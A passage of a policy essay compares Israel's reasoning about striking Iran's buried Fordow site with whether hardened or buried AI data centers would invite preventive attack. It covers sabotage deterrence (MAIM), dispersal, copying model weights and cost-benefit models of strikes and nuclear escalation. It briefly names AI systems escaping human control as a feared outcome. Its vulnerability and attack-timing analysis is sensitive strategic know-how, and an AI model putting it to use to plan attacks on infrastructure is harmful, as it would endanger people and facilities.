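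The dates make it hard to blame all of this on the decision not to strike in 2012. Iran began building Pickaxe Mountain in 2020 and produced the 60% uranium after 2021, both after the United States had left an agreement that Iran was then observing. The withdrawal may be to blame if the agreement would otherwise have held, or it may only have brought the problem forward if Iran would have expanded anyway once the limits expired. Either way, if a strike in 2012 had gained three years, that delay would have ended by 2015, long before the stock began to grow.

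Events also exposed a weakness in the model used earlier, which treated a peaceful solution as permanent. Diplomacy solved the problem for only about three years after January 2016. The effect of force has not lasted either. The next war began only eight months after the June 2025 war ended, and American and Iranian forces were still exchanging fire in November 2026, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). An assessment of a strike's drawbacks has to include the wars needed to preserve its effect.

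Barak's doubt about the United States is harder to judge. He thought American action "extremely unlikely", yet American bombers eventually did what Israel could not, though only after Israel had been fighting for nine days. That timing is equally consistent with a president who was willing to act all along and one who had to be drawn in. Obama, whose promise Barak was judging in 2012, never had to decide whether to strike, because the agreement came first.

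On balance, the record supports waiting in 2012, mainly because Barak's deadline rested on a mistaken assumption about America and because the worst growth in Iran's nuclear program began only six years later. It gives much less support to waiting after 2021, when inspectors were reporting a growing stock of 60% uranium and Iran was tunneling into a second mountain. The case for urgency was by then stronger than Barak's had ever been, and it depended more on the uranium stock than on how deeply the sites were buried.

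## What immunity would mean for an AI data center

An AI data center produces a computer file that its owner can copy to another country within minutes, whereas Iran has to store its enriched uranium at a physical site. As with Fordow, immunity means that an attack can no longer cause a delay long enough to count as a success. With AI, it is less obvious what the attacker is trying to delay, and a developer can be immune in one respect and vulnerable in another.

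### Clusters, training and weights

The models behind chatbots consist mainly of billions of numbers, called weights, which a fairly short program uses to turn an input into an output. During training, the model predicts the next word in a passage of text, and software adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error in that prediction. Developers repeat this over trillions of words, then train the model further on tasks such as programming. One chip would take far too long, so they divide the work among tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging their results. Such a group of chips, together with its power supply and cooling, is called an AI cluster.

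The finished weights take up very little room. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, for example, has 340 billion weights. At two bytes each, they fill 680 gigabytes, which would take about nine minutes to send over a 10-gigabit connection. Developers also save the weights regularly during training, as checkpoints, so that after a breakdown they lose only the work since the last save. One copy of a trained model can run on a few chips, but serving millions of people takes large clusters again.

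The biggest clusters use as much electricity as cities. San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks data centers through satellite pictures, permits and company statements. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put the Anthropic and Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November 2026, with 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2, in Tennessee, had 946, and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, had 824. The site figures cover only the computing hardware. With cooling and other losses at Epoch AI's default ratio, Colossus 2 would need about 1,320 megawatts. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

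### Who attacks, and what they want to delay

A data center's immunity depends on the attacker and its means as much as Fordow's did. In 2026 Iran could damage data centers across the Gulf with drones, but those drones could not have reached Tennessee. An attacker could also use cyberattacks, which are part of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that states deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. A cluster under a mountain may be as vulnerable to cyberattacks as one in a field.

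The intended effect of an attack is harder to specify, because the attacker might want to keep a rival from having a particular model, from running it on a large scale, or from training the next one. Suppose a developer finished training a model yesterday, sent a copy of the weights abroad, and keeps nearly all its chips at one site. Destroying the site could no longer deprive the developer of the model, but it would leave the developer with little ability to run it, and none to train a successor until it found more chips.

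How long the delay must last depends on how fast the field moves. If the largest site keeps doubling its capacity every seven months, it will grow by a factor of 1.8 during a six-month delay and by a factor of 35 during the three years that Barak thought a strike might gain. A delay of months might therefore be enough for an attacker in an AI race, though Israel wanted years. That would make immunity harder to reach, because even moderate damage would count as a success. But the doubling trend is only about two years old and may not last.

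### Protecting the building

Two wars in 2026 showed how vulnerable ordinary data centers are. In early March, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In Bahrain, a strike near a third site damaged it, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported outages in banking and payments. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) quotes AWS as saying that the strikes caused structural damage and cut power, and that the water used to put out the fires caused further damage.

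In April a second group of AWS data centers in Bahrain failed, taking the whole region offline. On 15 September the company said it could not recover anything that customers had kept only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three Emirati zones. Most customers had already moved. AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, which suggests an outage of at least nine months.

In October 2026 Ukraine hit five data centers in Russia, three of them owned by the technology company Yandex, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026). Most experts expected repairs to take months, if not years. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) cites an industry source who thought replacement equipment could take up to six months to arrive. Two of the Yandex sites housed the company's three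 supercomputers, according to TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* (2026).

One of the five sites, the Balakovo data center of Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, was still under construction. Work began in 2021 and was due to finish in 2027. Mediasat's *Ukrainian drones strike a Russian bank’s data center for the first time* (2026) reports that the bank's services ran normally after the attack and that it was not clear whether the project would be late. A strike on an unfinished site may not interrupt any service, so outsiders can judge its success only by how late the site opens.

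Most of this evidence concerns cloud services, not the training of advanced AI. Yandex's supercomputers were tiny compared with Colossus 2. Mikhail Klimarev, a Russian internet activist quoted by Hürriyet Daily News, said the attacks set Russia "far behind in the AI race", but gave no estimate of the delay. Even so, a surface data center is not immune to an attacker that has it within range and would be satisfied with a delay of a few months.

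#### Putting a cluster underground

Burying a cluster is much harder than burying centrifuges, mainly because of heat. Modern centrifuge plants use roughly 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU. Even if Iran's old machines needed ten times as much, all 2,784 at Fordow would have drawn only about 0.16 megawatts. The hardware at Colossus 2 can draw almost 6,000 times that, and nearly all of it turns into heat. A developer who put the chips under a mountain would still have to release that heat outside. Epoch AI (2026), in a profile of the site updated in August, projects about 1,390 megawatts of cooling capacity, much of it in arrays of large outdoor coolers. Epoch AI sometimes estimates a site's computing power from its visible coolers, so outsiders might be able to estimate the size of even a buried cluster.

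Electricity is a similar problem. Developers of the largest planned campuses intend to run their own power plants off the grid, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), while others will combine grid power with smaller plants on site. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk wants to build a $24 billion gas-powered AI supercomputer* notes that the two Colossus sites already need large numbers of gas turbines. A campus that generates all its own power no longer depends on a distant grid, but it does depend on a fuel supply and on the power plant, which is another large installation at the surface.

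Governments and companies are already considering protected sites. Reuters reported in September that the UAE was rethinking a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times). In April, Iran's armed forces had released a video that named the project's first phase as a potential target and showed its supposed location on a map. According to Reuters' anonymous sources, the UAE will probably spread most of the campus over several locations. Officials were also considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete and underground buildings, with the most sensitive facilities inside mountains. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said work was progressing as planned.

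Russia's digital ministry has recommended underground, rock or bunker sites as options for strategically important data centers. The telecoms company Rostelecom is discussing such a site with the mining company Norilsk Nickel, according to Kommersant (2026). In the United States, Traysar and Armada want to bury modular AI data centers for military use (ServerNews, *Traysar и Armada разрабатывают быстрозакапываемые ИИ ЦОД для американских военных*). *Renaissance unveils subterranean data centre design* (Salivio, 2026) describes a more ambitious design, which its vendor says could hold 1,000 megawatts underground on 30 acres. The vendor hopes for its first deals in 2027.

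The Emirati campus and the Renaissance design are large enough for frontier AI, but the campus is under review and the design is a sales proposal. The other plans are small. Armada's largest module uses 10 megawatts. An expert quoted by Inc. Russia (2026) expects Russia to need five to ten buried sites of 5 to 10 megawatts each by 2031. Together they would have at most about a tenth of Colossus 2's power.

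Cost may limit a buried cluster less than cooling and construction time. A consultant in the same article estimates that burial adds 30 to 40% to the price of a Russian data center. A surface one costs about $15 million per megawatt, so burial adds roughly $5 million per megawatt. Epoch AI projects that Colossus 2 will cost $58 billion for 1,531 megawatts, or $38 million per megawatt, so the same $5 million would add only about 14%. This comparison is crude because the Russian estimate comes from much smaller projects.

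A protected building gradually becomes harder to destroy during construction, and outsiders can watch much of that work. Even a surface campus takes years to build. Crusoe, an American developer, plans to start building at Jayton, Texas, in January 2027 and open the first of two buildings in May 2029, according to TechRadar's *Massive 1.5 million sq ft data center campus planned for West Texas*. Building underground would presumably take longer. Adding chips to an existing site can be much faster. Colossus 1 grew from the equivalent of 100,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips to 200,000 between September 2024 and February 2025, according to Epoch AI's records. Iran followed a similar pattern at Fordow, spending years on the tunnels and then installing most of the centrifuges within a few months. An adversary that waited to see chips going into a buried hall could have very little time left to strike.

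### Spreading the computing over several sites

A developer can also split its computing among distant sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, a 2025 paper on governing such systems, distinguishes two forms. In distributed training, one organization coordinates several distant data centers, as OpenAI did to train GPT-4.5. In decentralized training, many contributors supply computers and nobody is in overall charge. The paper's example of training at a single location is xAI's Grok 3.

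Communication is the main difficulty, because links between cities are slower than links inside a building. *PowerScale* (2026) compares two ways of dividing training between sites. If each site holds one part of the model, as in Microsoft's "AI superfactory", the sites need constant, high-capacity connections. If each site holds the whole model and trains it on a different share of the data, the sites only have to combine their weights occasionally, so a slow connection does less harm. The second method also leaves a recent copy of the weights at every site.

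Large companies have used several sites for years. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model in more than one data center and that, according to an industry analyst, Microsoft has signed deals worth over $10 billion for fiber to connect its data centers. Training over the ordinary internet is far behind. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* finds that such training is growing about 20-fold a year but is unlikely to gather as much computing power as the leading companies this decade.

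To see how much dispersal helps, suppose a developer trains on $n$ equal sites, with $R$ months of work left and recent checkpoints stored safely. If an attacker destroys $k$ of the sites and the developer cannot replace them, the remaining work takes $nR/(n-k)$ months, so the delay is

$$d = R\,\frac{k}{n-k}.$$

With three months left, losing one of two sites adds three months. Losing one of twelve adds about eight days, but losing six of twelve also adds three months. Dispersal therefore gives immunity only against an attacker that can't hit a large share of the sites. The formula also assumes that the surviving sites keep working normally. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a system that trained a model across three public supercomputers and lets sites join a run late or leave on schedule. That model had only 0.6 billion weights, and sites hit by an air strike would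 drop out unscheduled.

Neither Yandex nor AWS had spread its computing widely enough. Yandex had rehearsed for the loss of one data center and then lost three of its five or six within four days (reports differ on the total). AWS divides each region into separate zones so that a failure in one won't stop the others, but it said the damage in Bahrain was more than that design could withstand. Both companies had prepared for accidents, which seldom hit several sites in the same week, but an enemy can choose to hit several in that time.

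Spreading a training run over many sites would not necessarily hide it either. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run over a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometers. Each site would need about 830 megawatts, as much as Abilene has now, and satellites would find them all. Data centers become harder to find below 100 megawatts, according to Epoch AI, but the developer would need more than a hundred sites to keep each one that small. Epoch AI also expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites before they spread training across sites this way, because a single site is simpler.

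Building data centers abroad may protect a developer more than adding sites at home. Ukraine limited the damage from Russian attacks by storing critical data in allied countries, whereas Russian law keeps data inside Russia. An attacker that wants to destroy computers in a third country has to attack that country too. According to Tom's Hardware, SpaceX has proposed putting computers in orbit, on satellites that would each supply up to 150 kilowatts. Matching Colossus 2's power would take about 6,300 of them.

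Dispersal protects a developer gradually, with each new site and connection. Outsiders can see the large buildings and may learn of the fiber contracts, but they would find it much harder to tell which sites are working on the same model, or whether the developer could keep training after losing several of them.

### Copying the weights

A model's weights become safe as soon as a copy reaches a place the attacker can't find or reach. Until then, destroying the data center could destroy the model, but after that an attack can only deprive the developer of computing power. This can happen before training ends, since the developer can send each checkpoint elsewhere. If the site were then attacked, the developer would lose the work done since the last copy and the time needed to find other chips.

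Yandex recovered 97.16% of the affected customer data. According to TechRadar, it could not restore the rest because the equipment was damaged and no backups existed. Customers who had switched on Yandex's backup tools lost nothing. Model weights are even easier to back up than a bank's records, because they stop changing once training is over.

Outsiders would almost certainly miss the moment an AI model was transferred. Iran needs at least one vehicle to move 441 kilograms of uranium, and analysts can look for vehicles in satellite images. Transferring a 680-gigabyte model looks like ordinary network traffic. Spies might learn of the transfer, but a public launch of the model would come too late to serve as a warning.

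A developer also has a reason to avoid making many copies of a model's weights, because each copy is another target for thieves. A company that worries mainly about espionage might keep the weights on a few closely guarded machines, which would make them easier to destroy. But an attacker could not count on destroying every copy, because it would have to know about all of them, and its rival would still have the model if it missed one.

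### Know-how and the supply of chips

Barak counted knowledge among the things that would make Iran immune, and knowledge also survives the loss of a data center. A developer that has trained a good model knows which data and methods worked, so it can skip many failed experiments when it starts again. This advantage builds up gradually. Outsiders can follow part of this progress through published research and released models, but companies keep many of their methods secret.

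An AI developer that loses a data center needs chips as well as know-how to recover, and most developers buy their chips from others. Iran, by contrast, could make its own centrifuges until Israel bombed the factories in 2025. After the strikes on Yandex, market participants expected higher prices for servers and cloud services in Russia, The Insider reports, and interest in data centers in Kazakhstan increased. Without spare hardware, even a developer with excellent engineers could be stuck for months. If it could rent enough computing elsewhere, it might resume within weeks, and the attacker would have gained almost nothing.

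### Fordow and a large cluster compared

| | Fordow | A large AI cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 2,784 centrifuges in tunnels, 67 to 100 meters deep by press estimates | Several large surface buildings |
| Power | About 0.16 megawatts for the centrifuges, on a rough estimate | 946 megawatts for the hardware at Colossus 2 |
| Heat | Little | Nearly all the power it draws |
| What survives destruction | Uranium stored elsewhere, spare centrifuges, know-how | Copied weights, computing at other sites, know-how |
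| Time to rebuild | No sign of repairs 16 months after the 2025 raid | Up to six months for equipment at Yandex; over two years for a new campus |
| What outsiders can read | Location, and enrichment level while inspectors had access | Location and approximate size |

The rebuilding times are not directly comparable. Iran may have left Fordow unrepaired because it expected to be bombed again, while according to Mediasat, the estimate for Yandex holds only if no new attacks follow.

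Outsiders can estimate a cluster's size fairly well. About 80% of Epoch AI's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) puts the computing capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger, in northern China, at 7% of Colossus 2's. In November, Epoch AI lowered its estimate of Horinger's power from 184 to 170 megawatts and its count of the site's main chip from 118,000 to about 105,000, according to *AI data centers updates* (2026). Errors of that size would hardly matter to a government deciding whether a rival was building a frontier cluster.

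A cluster's purpose is much harder to determine. Epoch AI points out that the same data center may run experiments, train models and serve customers. Its owner may not be its user, either; SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, but Anthropic uses it. Inspectors measured enrichment at Fordow, but no international agency takes comparable measurements inside AI clusters. Satellite images of the coolers can't show whether a training run has just started or is nearly finished.

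## Whether building a protected AI cluster invites early attack

Outsiders can follow the construction of an AI cluster in satellite pictures. But they probably wouldn't notice when its owner copied a model's weights, and they might not have a bomb that could reach chips inside a mountain. A government that feared a rival's cluster could therefore reason as Barak did about Fordow and conclude that it should attack during construction, because an attack would achieve little once the rival had finished the cluster or copied the model.

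Like Barak's argument, this one has five premises:

1. The rival will probably use the cluster to gain overwhelming power, or will lose control of an AI system it trains there.
2. An attack during construction would delay this significantly.
3. Once the rival has protected the cluster, or has a copy of the model safe elsewhere, no attack could.
4. The outcome would be worse than the conflict that an attack would start.
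5. The attacker cannot rely on anybody else to act later.

Several writers have argued for parts of this. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in TIME for an international moratorium on advanced AI. He wrote that its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", a passage quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, accepts narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort after diplomacy has failed. (Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task.) Hendrycks and Khoja come closest to Barak's reasoning in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), where they warn that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost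 hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models.

None of these writers links the decision to attack to how far construction has progressed. That link is an inference from the Iranian case, and it creates a problem for the draft treaty. A cluster under a mountain might become immune to attack while diplomats were still talking, so last resort and last opportunity can conflict, as in Barak's necessity test. A rule that permits force only after diplomacy fails would then either allow it too late or tempt governments to give up on diplomacy early.

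### Threats that need a vulnerable target

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the most developed proposal for using such threats. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, in the paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect that a state with sole control of superintelligence could invent weapons that defeat even a nuclear arsenal. Its rivals could not trust it to hold back, and they would suffer too if it lost control of its AI. Each state will therefore threaten to sabotage any project that comes too close to superintelligence, and states that expect sabotage will not try to build it.

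Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. A small lead could then grow very quickly. They say most projections put the time from the start of a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would give rivals time to act.

MIRI describes the threats as escalating from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting at the low end gives the other side a chance to stop and lets the attacker find out whether it needs to go further. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which presents the idea to general readers, suggests that the United States might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centers, and that China's or Russia's leader would respond in the same way to an American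 project.

All of this depends on the target remaining vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that it is, because data centers are too large and too hot to put underground easily, most AI companies have lax security, and a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses, they say, would take a long time and hold back a company's AI work. They also advise states not to harden their projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

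Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, lists further policies for people who favor MAIM, most of them from the original paper. One is to build data centers in remote places, away from important military and civilian sites, so that sabotage would kill fewer people and be less likely to escalate. In the earlier model, this makes an attack more attractive, because a strike is worth making if its downside for the attacker is 20 but not if it is 30. Supporters of MAIM can accept that because they want rivals to believe the threat, but a builder who follows the advice is betting that nobody will carry it out.

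MAIM favors waiting and Barak's argument favors striking early because they rest on different assumptions about how long a strike would remain effective. In the model, waiting is better as long as a later strike would work as well as an early one. A state that could disrupt an intelligence recursion when it began would have no reason to bomb a half-built data center. Hardening the data center takes that option away and creates a deadline like Barak's, after which a strike would no longer work.

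Hendrycks and Khoja come close to this conclusion. They write that if a rival hardens its projects, refuses to negotiate or open them to outsiders, and ignores milder sabotage, other states will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions" and could justifiably consider "sober next steps". They don't specify the steps, but a worried government could easily take the phrase to mean bombing the site before the rival finishes it.

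The essay also compares MAIM to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". The comparison is less encouraging than intended. The United States bombed Fordow more than twelve years after Iran had filled it with centrifuges, so the raid did not come before the site's protection was complete. The inspectors left afterward, and five months after the essay appeared the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

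### Critics of MAIM

AI improves gradually, without a signal as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a state could approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which clearly justified an attack. MIRI adds that a threat to act once AI systems are doing all the research leaves almost no margin for error. It also finds the proposal circular, because a state is supposed to demand inspections by threatening sabotage but can't tell when to carry out the threat unless it already has inspectors.

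Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and rivals still seem unwilling to test the limit. This is a fair answer about deterrence, but it is less helpful to a government deciding whether to bomb a particular building site, which must know what the building is for.

MIRI would rather draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or at the concentration of computing power in data centers. That would make the building itself an easily observed trigger, but it would also forbid much ordinary business. MIRI accepts this because it wants to prevent advanced AI development altogether.

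Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), researchers at RAND, an American research institute, doubt that the threat would stop anyone. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, they argued that a state that halts its program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged, so it may as well continue. Their argument leaves out the hardware, since a developer that agrees not to train a superintelligence can still use its chips to serve customers, which it couldn't do if its data center were destroyed.

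Their objection about capability is stronger. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The American raid of June 2025 used seven B-2 bombers and 14 of the heaviest bunker-busting bombs on two sites, RUSI reports, against air defenses that apparently never detected the aircraft. But the Modern War Institute at West Point notes that planned American campuses, such as an 11-gigawatt site in Texas, concentrate economic and military value in "a handful of fixed sites". An attacker that wanted to stop a single exceptional cluster, rather than all American AI development, might need to hit only one target instead of Mazarr's hundreds.

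Mazarr thinks such threats would make each side study the other with near-paranoid intensity, in what the earlier RAND commentary called "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He proposes almost the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and each would hide, disperse and harden its own so that an attack could not succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, likewise proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

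One group of specialists advises leaving clusters vulnerable and another advises protecting them, both for the sake of stability. Both outcomes could be stable, because neither side faces a deadline while both sides' clusters stay vulnerable, and neither has anything useful to bomb once both sides' clusters are immune. The danger comes during the transition from vulnerability to immunity, when a government can still attack but expects to lose the ability soon. Judging by the 28 months that Crusoe allows for its surface campus at Jayton, that period would last years for a buried cluster. Mazarr's promise not to attack would have to hold throughout, and he concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

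### What the rival intends

A large AI cluster is easier to explain innocently than Fordow was, because companies build such clusters to make money. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is preparing a bid for dominance. If a rival with that aim would certainly build a large cluster, and a rival with only commercial aims would build one 80% of the time, seeing the cluster should raise the government's estimate only to about 12%.

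Burying a cluster used to be much more suspicious. When Hendrycks and Khoja were writing in September 2025, a commercial rival had little reason to spend money on a bunker. If 90% of aggressive rivals but only 10% of commercial ones would bury their chips, seeing a buried cluster raises the chance that its builder is aggressive from 10% to 50%.

That changed in 2026, when Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centers in the Gulf. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) calls the strikes the first deliberate physical attack on private data centers in military history. Iran's Revolutionary Guards then published a target list with dozens of sites run by Microsoft, Google and other American companies. Within days of the strikes, *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) urged governments to spread data centers out and treat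 them as critical infrastructure. If 60% of commercial builders would now bury their most valuable chips, burial raises the 10% estimate only to 14%. Burial alone is therefore weaker evidence than it was, though a refusal to let anyone inspect the site would still be informative, as Hendrycks and Khoja say.

A rival might also achieve dominance without seeking it, or lose control of its AI. The claim that one cluster could lead to either result is much more speculative than the claim that centrifuges could make bomb material. Delaney estimates about a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Mazarr expects advanced AI to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that neither side ever faces a single decisive moment. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that political leaders will probably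 dismiss the threat as science fiction because they have no experience of anything like it. That would make preventive war less likely, but it could also lead them to neglect the danger of losing control of AI.

### How much delay an attack would buy

An attack on a construction site destroys only what the builder has built so far. If a campus takes 28 months to build and the builder can start again immediately at the same speed, an attack in the fourth month delays it by about four months, and one in the 24th month delays it by about two years. The attacker therefore gains the most time by striking just before the site becomes protected. If the builder completes the rock or concrete cover in the twelfth month, no earlier attack can delay the campus by much more than a year.

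This complicates the argument, because an attacker has to strike before the protection works but would cause a longer delay by waiting. The attacker would have to know to within a few months when the protection would start to work, and Israel's estimate of when Fordow would be safe from American bombs was wrong by years. Timing an attack on a data center is harder still because developers install the chips late, and if the attack comes before the chips arrive, the builder can send them to another site. Fordow raised the same problem in 2009, when its halls were empty.

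Delaney counts sabotage as successful if it delays American AI by at least six months. A well-timed attack on the only cluster of its kind might cause that delay. But the developer would keep its knowledge, its earlier models and any other clusters, and could rent computing power elsewhere.

Better training methods also reduce how long any delay is useful. One reader of Delaney's essay calculated that if developers keep making training about three times as efficient each year, a run that costs $1 billion today will cost about $4 million in five years. At that rate, a run that needs all of Colossus 2's 946 megawatts would need about 105 megawatts two years later. Epoch AI says data centers become harder to find below 100 megawatts. An attacker that gained two years by destroying the large cluster could then face a competitor that no longer needed one. The time in which such attacks can work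 is therefore also running out, but construction has little to do with it, and bombing a building site would not extend it.

### A rival with nuclear weapons

In the earlier example, an Iranian bomb would be a loss of 100 for Israel, and Israel should not strike if striking would bring it a loss of more than 27. A war between the United States and China would exceed that limit many times over, unless the feared loss $L$ is also far larger. People who fear superintelligence say it is, so the model must include a way to compare two enormous losses.

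Let $e$ be the chance that the attack leads to a nuclear war, and $N$ the loss from that war. If the other costs of the strike are small by comparison, then $c = eN$, and the earlier condition $c < qL(p-s)$ becomes

$$e < q\,(p-s)\,\frac{L}{N}.$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the cluster leads to the feared outcome if nobody stops it. As before, the strike has a 60% chance of preventing that outcome and waiting has a 30% chance of solving the problem, so $p - s$ is 0.3. The table gives the highest risk of nuclear war at which a strike would still make sense.

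| Chance that the cluster leads to the feared outcome | Nuclear war is twice as bad as that outcome | Equally bad | Half as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13.5% | 27% | 54% |
| 50% | 7.5% | 15% | 30% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 3% | 6% |

If the two outcomes are equally bad, only their probabilities matter. A government that gave the cluster a 10% chance of leading to its own domination could justify bombing a nuclear-armed rival only if it put the risk of nuclear war below 3%. Someone who thinks uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everybody could reasonably set $L$ at several times $N$, since many people would survive a nuclear war, and would then accept a higher risk of war. They might also think that waiting has little chance of solving the problem. Evidence from Iran cannot settle disagreements about these judgments.

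Powell's condition for preventive war, $\Delta(1-k) > k$, supports the same conclusion. If a war would destroy half or more of the prize, no shift in power could be large enough to make fighting the better choice.

Some of the risk of escalation comes from the weapons themselves. Delaney notes that if China fired its long-range missiles at the United States, the Americans apparently could not be sure the warheads were conventional. An attack on a data center in Texas might look like the start of a nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney add that even a cyberattack carries some of this risk, because the 2018 US nuclear posture review said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging one with nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks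 harmless.

Wildeford and Delaney wrote in 2025 that people regarded missile attacks on data centers as "beyond the pale". That norm has weakened. Iran has hit data centers, analysts cited by The Washington Times (2026) say the United States has too, and Ukraine hit five in Russia, which has the world's largest nuclear arsenal. But Ukraine and Russia had already been at war for years, so these attacks suggest that nuclear weapons don't protect data centers once a war has begun. They give little reason to think that a country would start a war to destroy one. Delaney observes that an attack on American AI sites would seem less outlandish if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan.

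### Acting later, and acting by other means

In the earlier example, even a one-in-six chance of later American action made waiting the better choice for Israel. China and the United States have no stronger ally to wait for, so the fifth premise is more convincing in their case than in Israel's.

Unlike Israel, they could solve the problem by catching up. Delaney thinks China might prefer to follow closely behind the United States, partly by stealing model weights, and so never face a large gap. In the model, this raises $s$, the chance that waiting works. If $s$ reaches 0.6, an attack with a 60% chance of success is never worth making. Delaney adds that China's shortage of computing power might keep it behind even if it had the same models.

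The attacker's own abilities may also improve, as America's did against Fordow.

Cyberattacks are the main reason a buried cluster might not be immune, since rock doesn't stop malicious software. If the attacker loses only 2 units, rather than 20, by attempting sabotage, and the other numbers stay the same, sabotage is worth trying whenever it raises the chance of success by more than about two percentage points. An attacker with good access to the rival's networks therefore has less reason to bomb the site before the roof is finished.

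The effect may be brief, though. MIRI cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz but probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. AI developers watch their training runs closely, can return to an earlier checkpoint, and can switch off the power when chips start to fail. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed but never stopped the work. MIRI cautions that the sample is small.

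A steady campaign of this kind seems a more likely response to a protected cluster than an air raid. The reader who calculated the falling cost of training estimated a roughly 95% chance that China would use the milder forms of sabotage and a roughly 20% chance of direct strikes. These are one person's guesses, but Iran also faced years of sabotage, sanctions and threats before anyone bombed its enrichment plants.

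Cyberattacks may not remain an option. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of ballistic attack alone, "a dangerously unstable situation". If the owner of such a project were also burying it, that threat would last only until the site was deep enough to survive a strike, which is the closest parallel to Barak's argument.

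### How a builder could avoid setting a deadline

A government or company with a good reason to protect its chips can change what its rival fears, what its rival can see, and how suddenly the protection takes effect.

Announcing a peaceful purpose is the easiest step and the least convincing. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) studies how the United States could persuade adversaries that it would not use superior AI to trample them, and suggests that even a modest increase in their confidence might prevent a war. Delaney doubts that a promise made in advance could bind a country that nobody could later oppose, which is the commitment problem Fearon describes. One possible answer he mentions is to have the AI refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and block any successor AI that lacks the same rule, but he expects that the United States would be reluctant to constrain itself that much.

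Inspections let a rival check what a builder is doing instead of relying on a promise. Hendrycks and Khoja propose verifying where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centers. In Joshi's terms, inspectors shorten the detection time $T_d$, so a rival can wait longer before acting. A builder that offered inspections without being threatened would also avoid the circularity that MIRI found. But an inspector who learns how the power and cooling systems work also learns where to aim an attack. Iran's inspections ended when the bombing began, so a rival that wants to keep its inspectors has to refrain from attacking.

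A builder could also protect the site in stages, because in Powell's model gradual shifts in power give neither side a reason to fight. It could announce that it would move chips into a protected hall in batches, with an inspection before each batch. The 2015 agreement did something similar in reverse, leaving Fordow under its mountain but removing most of the centrifuges. However, chips can be installed quickly, so a builder that broke its word might fill the hall before anyone could respond.

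The degree of protection matters as well as the timing. A reinforced roof and air defenses might stop drones like those Iran sent against Amazon's data centers, but not an American or Chinese missile. The state most likely to fear the site could then still damage it, even though the site would be immune to more probable attackers.

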